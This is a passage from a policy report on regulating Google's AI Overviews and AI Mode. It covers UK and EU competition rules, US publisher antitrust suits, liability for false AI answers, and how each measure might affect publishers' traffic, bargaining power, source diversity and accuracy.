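The CMA also dropped a proposal to make Google publish figures on the factual accuracy of its answers. Google now only has to explain what it does to ensure and measure accuracy. The CMA reasoned that being the only company to publish figures would put Google at a disadvantage, because nobody could compare them with its rivals' results. But a regulator could run the comparison itself. Xu and colleagues checked AI Overviews without Google's help, and the same method would work on ChatGPT or Perplexity.

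Publishers gained more data. The CMA expects Google to report impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI features separately from the rest of Search. Google's new Search Console reports do this, and they arrived in the month the duty took effect. The CMA did not require separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google says are becoming one product.

The CMA also expects Google to label visits from AI features, so that a site's own software can follow what those visitors do. A shop could then see whether they buy more than visitors from ordinary links, which could help with the argument over whether the remaining clicks are worth more. But the labels appear in the CMA's guidance rather than the binding text, and Google may take a different approach if it can show that it complies.

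### Ranking

The UK's second rule, described in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), dates from 17 June 2026. It requires Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, "including in search generative AI features". Google must also explain how it ranks results, warn publishers of important changes and give them an effective way to raise concerns.

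This rule is relevant to whether Google favours YouTube in AI Overviews. Google may still cite YouTube often if its criteria would treat another video site the same way. The meaning of "ranking" is less clear inside a paragraph, where it could cover the choice of pages, the order of the citations or how much of the text each page supplies. A company could order its links fairly and still take most of the wording from one favoured source.

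The EU's main decision on ranking comes under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes extra duties on a few very large platforms. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, found on 23 July that Google ranks its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. The Commission fined Google and ordered it to stop.

The Commission's summary of this finding lists Google's services for shopping comparison, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games, but not AI Overviews or AI Mode. The finding therefore doesn't directly forbid Google from putting a generated answer above the links.

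The Commission was willing to treat sports results and translations, which are often complete answers on the results page, as services distinct from Search. In later cases, it could argue the same about generated answers. Google could reply that an AI Overview is a way of presenting search results, not a separate service that it could favour.

A decision in any such case might come late. The Commission opened this case in March 2024, before AI Overviews launched, and took 28 months to decide it. By then Google had extended the overviews to most of the world and introduced AI Mode.

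### Why publishers lost in American courts

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. But he has dismissed the publishers' suits, because publishers must also show that Google harmed them in a way that antitrust law forbids.

The first suit came from two small newspaper companies, one with two news sites in Arkansas and the other with 22 in Mississippi. They said Google was using its monopoly to make them supply news for its AI products without payment. In the March 2026 opinion in *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al.*, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Mehta had to treat their factual claims as true, including that Google supplied 95% of news publishers' search traffic and that sites which kept their pages out of its AI lost their place at the top of the ordinary results. So the dismissal does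 not mean that Google disproved either claim.

One of the publishers' arguments was tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also buy another. Mehta considered three candidates for the second product:

- News articles. Publishers supply these to Google and do not buy them, so there is only one exchange, of articles for search traffic.
- AI Overviews. The test is whether enough people want the two products separately for it to be efficient to sell them that way. Mehta found it hard to imagine demand for one type of search result apart from Search itself. If an overview were a separate product, he reasoned, almost every other kind of result could be one too.
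- Gemini. The chatbot may well be a separate product, but publishers do not buy it either.

He also doubted that the arrangement harmed Google's competitors, since Bing and DuckDuckGo can obtain the same articles.

Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued on a different theory. Penske called it reciprocal dealing, in which a company with market power provides something only if it gets something in return. This describes the bargain between Google and publishers better than tying does. But Google responded that neither company had shown an agreement, according to Whitford (2025) in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*.

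Mehta accepted that answer on 30 September 2026 and dismissed both suits. He reasoned that publishers had only an expectation of traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). In his view, the exchange of pages for visits that supported much of the web was a custom that Google could change.

Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but that antitrust law could not take the place of legislation. Chegg and Penske can appeal his ruling, which does not settle the copyright questions. Abu-Fadel notes that a federal appeals court recently upheld Thomson Reuters' win against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to train a competing product. Publishers could similarly argue that an overview competes with the article it summarises, although Google was not involved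 in that case.

The CMA and Mehta examined much the same conduct, but the CMA had much less to prove. It had to show only that the company had strategic market status and that the rule was proportionate to its aim, not that there was an agreement or a tie. On competition, Mehta noted that other search engines could obtain the same news, while the CMA was concerned that Google's position in search gives it an advantage over companies that sell only AI services.

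### Europe's open investigation

The European Commission has been investigating since December 2025 whether Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI breaks EU competition law. One question is whether publishers can refuse this use without losing their place in Google Search. EU law sets no deadline for a decision.

French publishers complained after AI Overviews reached France in July 2026, and in August the Commission issued a questionnaire about Google's opt-out. The opt-out matters to the case because it is harder to argue that Google forces sites to take part if they can opt out and keep their ordinary ranking. Publishers can answer that opting out is no real choice when Google will write the overview from other sites' pages.

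In March 2024, France's competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises about how it would negotiate with news publishers. Among other things, Google had used their articles to train Bard, its chatbot at the time, without telling them.

### Search data for competitors

Governments have also tried to help other search engines compete. The DMA requires Google to give these competitors data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click, on fair terms and without identifying anyone. In July 2026 the Commission issued an order specifying how Google must share this data. Google has challenged the data-sharing orders in court, according to a headline linked from PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026).

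The American remedies have a similar aim. Fortune (2025) reports that in September 2025 Mehta declined to break up Google but took steps to open its search data to competitors. He did not ban payments to companies such as Apple and Samsung for making Google their default search engine. The Tech Policy Press commentary *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies therefore do not address the conduct at the centre of the case.

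In December 2025, Judge Mehta wrote another 95 pages on the wording of the judgment in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia). Google had already said it would appeal the 2024 ruling, and Fortune wrote that a final resolution might not come until 2026 or 2027.

Better search data could help a smaller company find good pages. But these remedies would not make it send more readers to publishers, and it may well generate answers of its own. Click data will also become less informative if more people read the generated answer without clicking on a result.

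### Who is responsible for a false answer?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects a search engine from liability for other people's words that it shows in links and snippets. The law does not protect a company that is itself "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the material.

A generated answer is new text from the company's own model, so it is doubtful that Section 230 covers it. A company could argue that the answer only condenses other people's pages. That argument is most plausible when the false statement appears in a cited page, as it did in the satirical post about the Jake Paul fight. It is much weaker when every source is accurate and the model combines them wrongly.

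Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace consultant, sued Microsoft in 2023, alleging that Bing had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had gone to prison for plotting to wage war against the United States. Each half of the combined biography was true of one of the men, and a page of links would probably have kept the two separate. In 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so it did not decide who was the author of the combined text.

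Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview. The company says the overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it, and says it lost customers as a result.

OpenAI won a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about mistakes, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had no losses to show.

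The reasoning may not carry over to Google Search. AI Overviews often appear when no one has asked for them, and readers may have no reason to doubt them. Li and Aral's experiment suggests that links make readers less likely to doubt an answer, since even invented references raised people's trust. A court that asks how a reasonable reader would understand an answer should consider its citations as well as its warning label.

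Search companies also face a conflict between two defences. In the Baidu case, the court protected the search engine's choice of results as its own speech. A company that describes a generated answer as its own speech may find it harder to argue that any false statements in it are somebody else's.

### Audits and diversity

Several publishers and trade groups asked for an independent audit before the UK rule took effect. Google called outside audits inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA decided to rely on reports that Google submits every six months in the first year and normally once a year after that. The CMA can still commission an outside expert if it has concerns.

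The EU's Digital Services Act goes further on paper. It requires Google to have Search independently audited every year and to assess the risks Search poses to society, including to media diversity. Approved researchers can request internal data to study those risks. They could ask for the record of retrieved pages that Strauss and colleagues want companies to provide, but they would have to persuade regulators that they need it.

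No authority has set a minimum level of diversity for generated answers. The closest is the UK rule, under which attribution should also reflect user experience, "design aesthetics and source diversity". Google remains free to decide how much weight to give diversity.

A stricter duty would be difficult to write. Google could meet a requirement to cite a minimum number of sites by citing nine that all agree. A rule about viewpoints would require someone to decide which positions deserve to be included, and few people would want a government to do that for every political question. A duty to publish the results of regular tests would be easier to defend, because it would expose one-sided answers without dictating their content.

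### What could each measure change?

The table compares the likely effects. They are predictions, since most of the measures are too new for anyone to have measured.

| Measure | Publishers' traffic | Bargaining power | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse | Little, unless many sites leave together | More for sites with unique material | May fall if large groups of sites leave | May fall if reliable sites leave |
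| Duty to credit | Perhaps a few more clicks | Better evidence of use | Little | Easier for readers to check |
| Fair ranking | Moves visits between sites | Little | Less favouring of a company's own sites | Little |
| Shared search data | Moves visits between search engines | More possible buyers | More, if people use several services | Depends on the new services |
| Compulsory payment | None directly | Large | Depends on whether small sites are paid | Better only if it funds original work |
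| Liability for errors | Higher if companies show fewer answers | Little | Companies may avoid risky subjects | Probably the largest gain |

Some of these aims conflict. The more useful a publisher's work is, the more the publisher can gain by withholding it, and the worse the generated answer is for readers without it. Paying publishers avoids this conflict because their work stays available, but none of the UK and EU measures adopted in 2026 requires Google to pay for using that work in generated answers.

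Liability would most directly affect accuracy, because it would give companies a reason to check statements about named people before showing them, much as Xu and colleagues did afterwards. However, a company might also suppress accurate but damaging information, such as a restaurant's failed hygiene inspection.

None of the measures limits how often Google shows an overview or where it puts one. In the field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, nearly all the lost clicks came from overviews at the very top of the page, so a rule on placement could affect traffic more than any of the measures in the table. Such a rule could also make search slower for people who want a quick answer. The CMA can demand evidence from Google, and could start with the results of any tests in which Google moved or hid its overviews.
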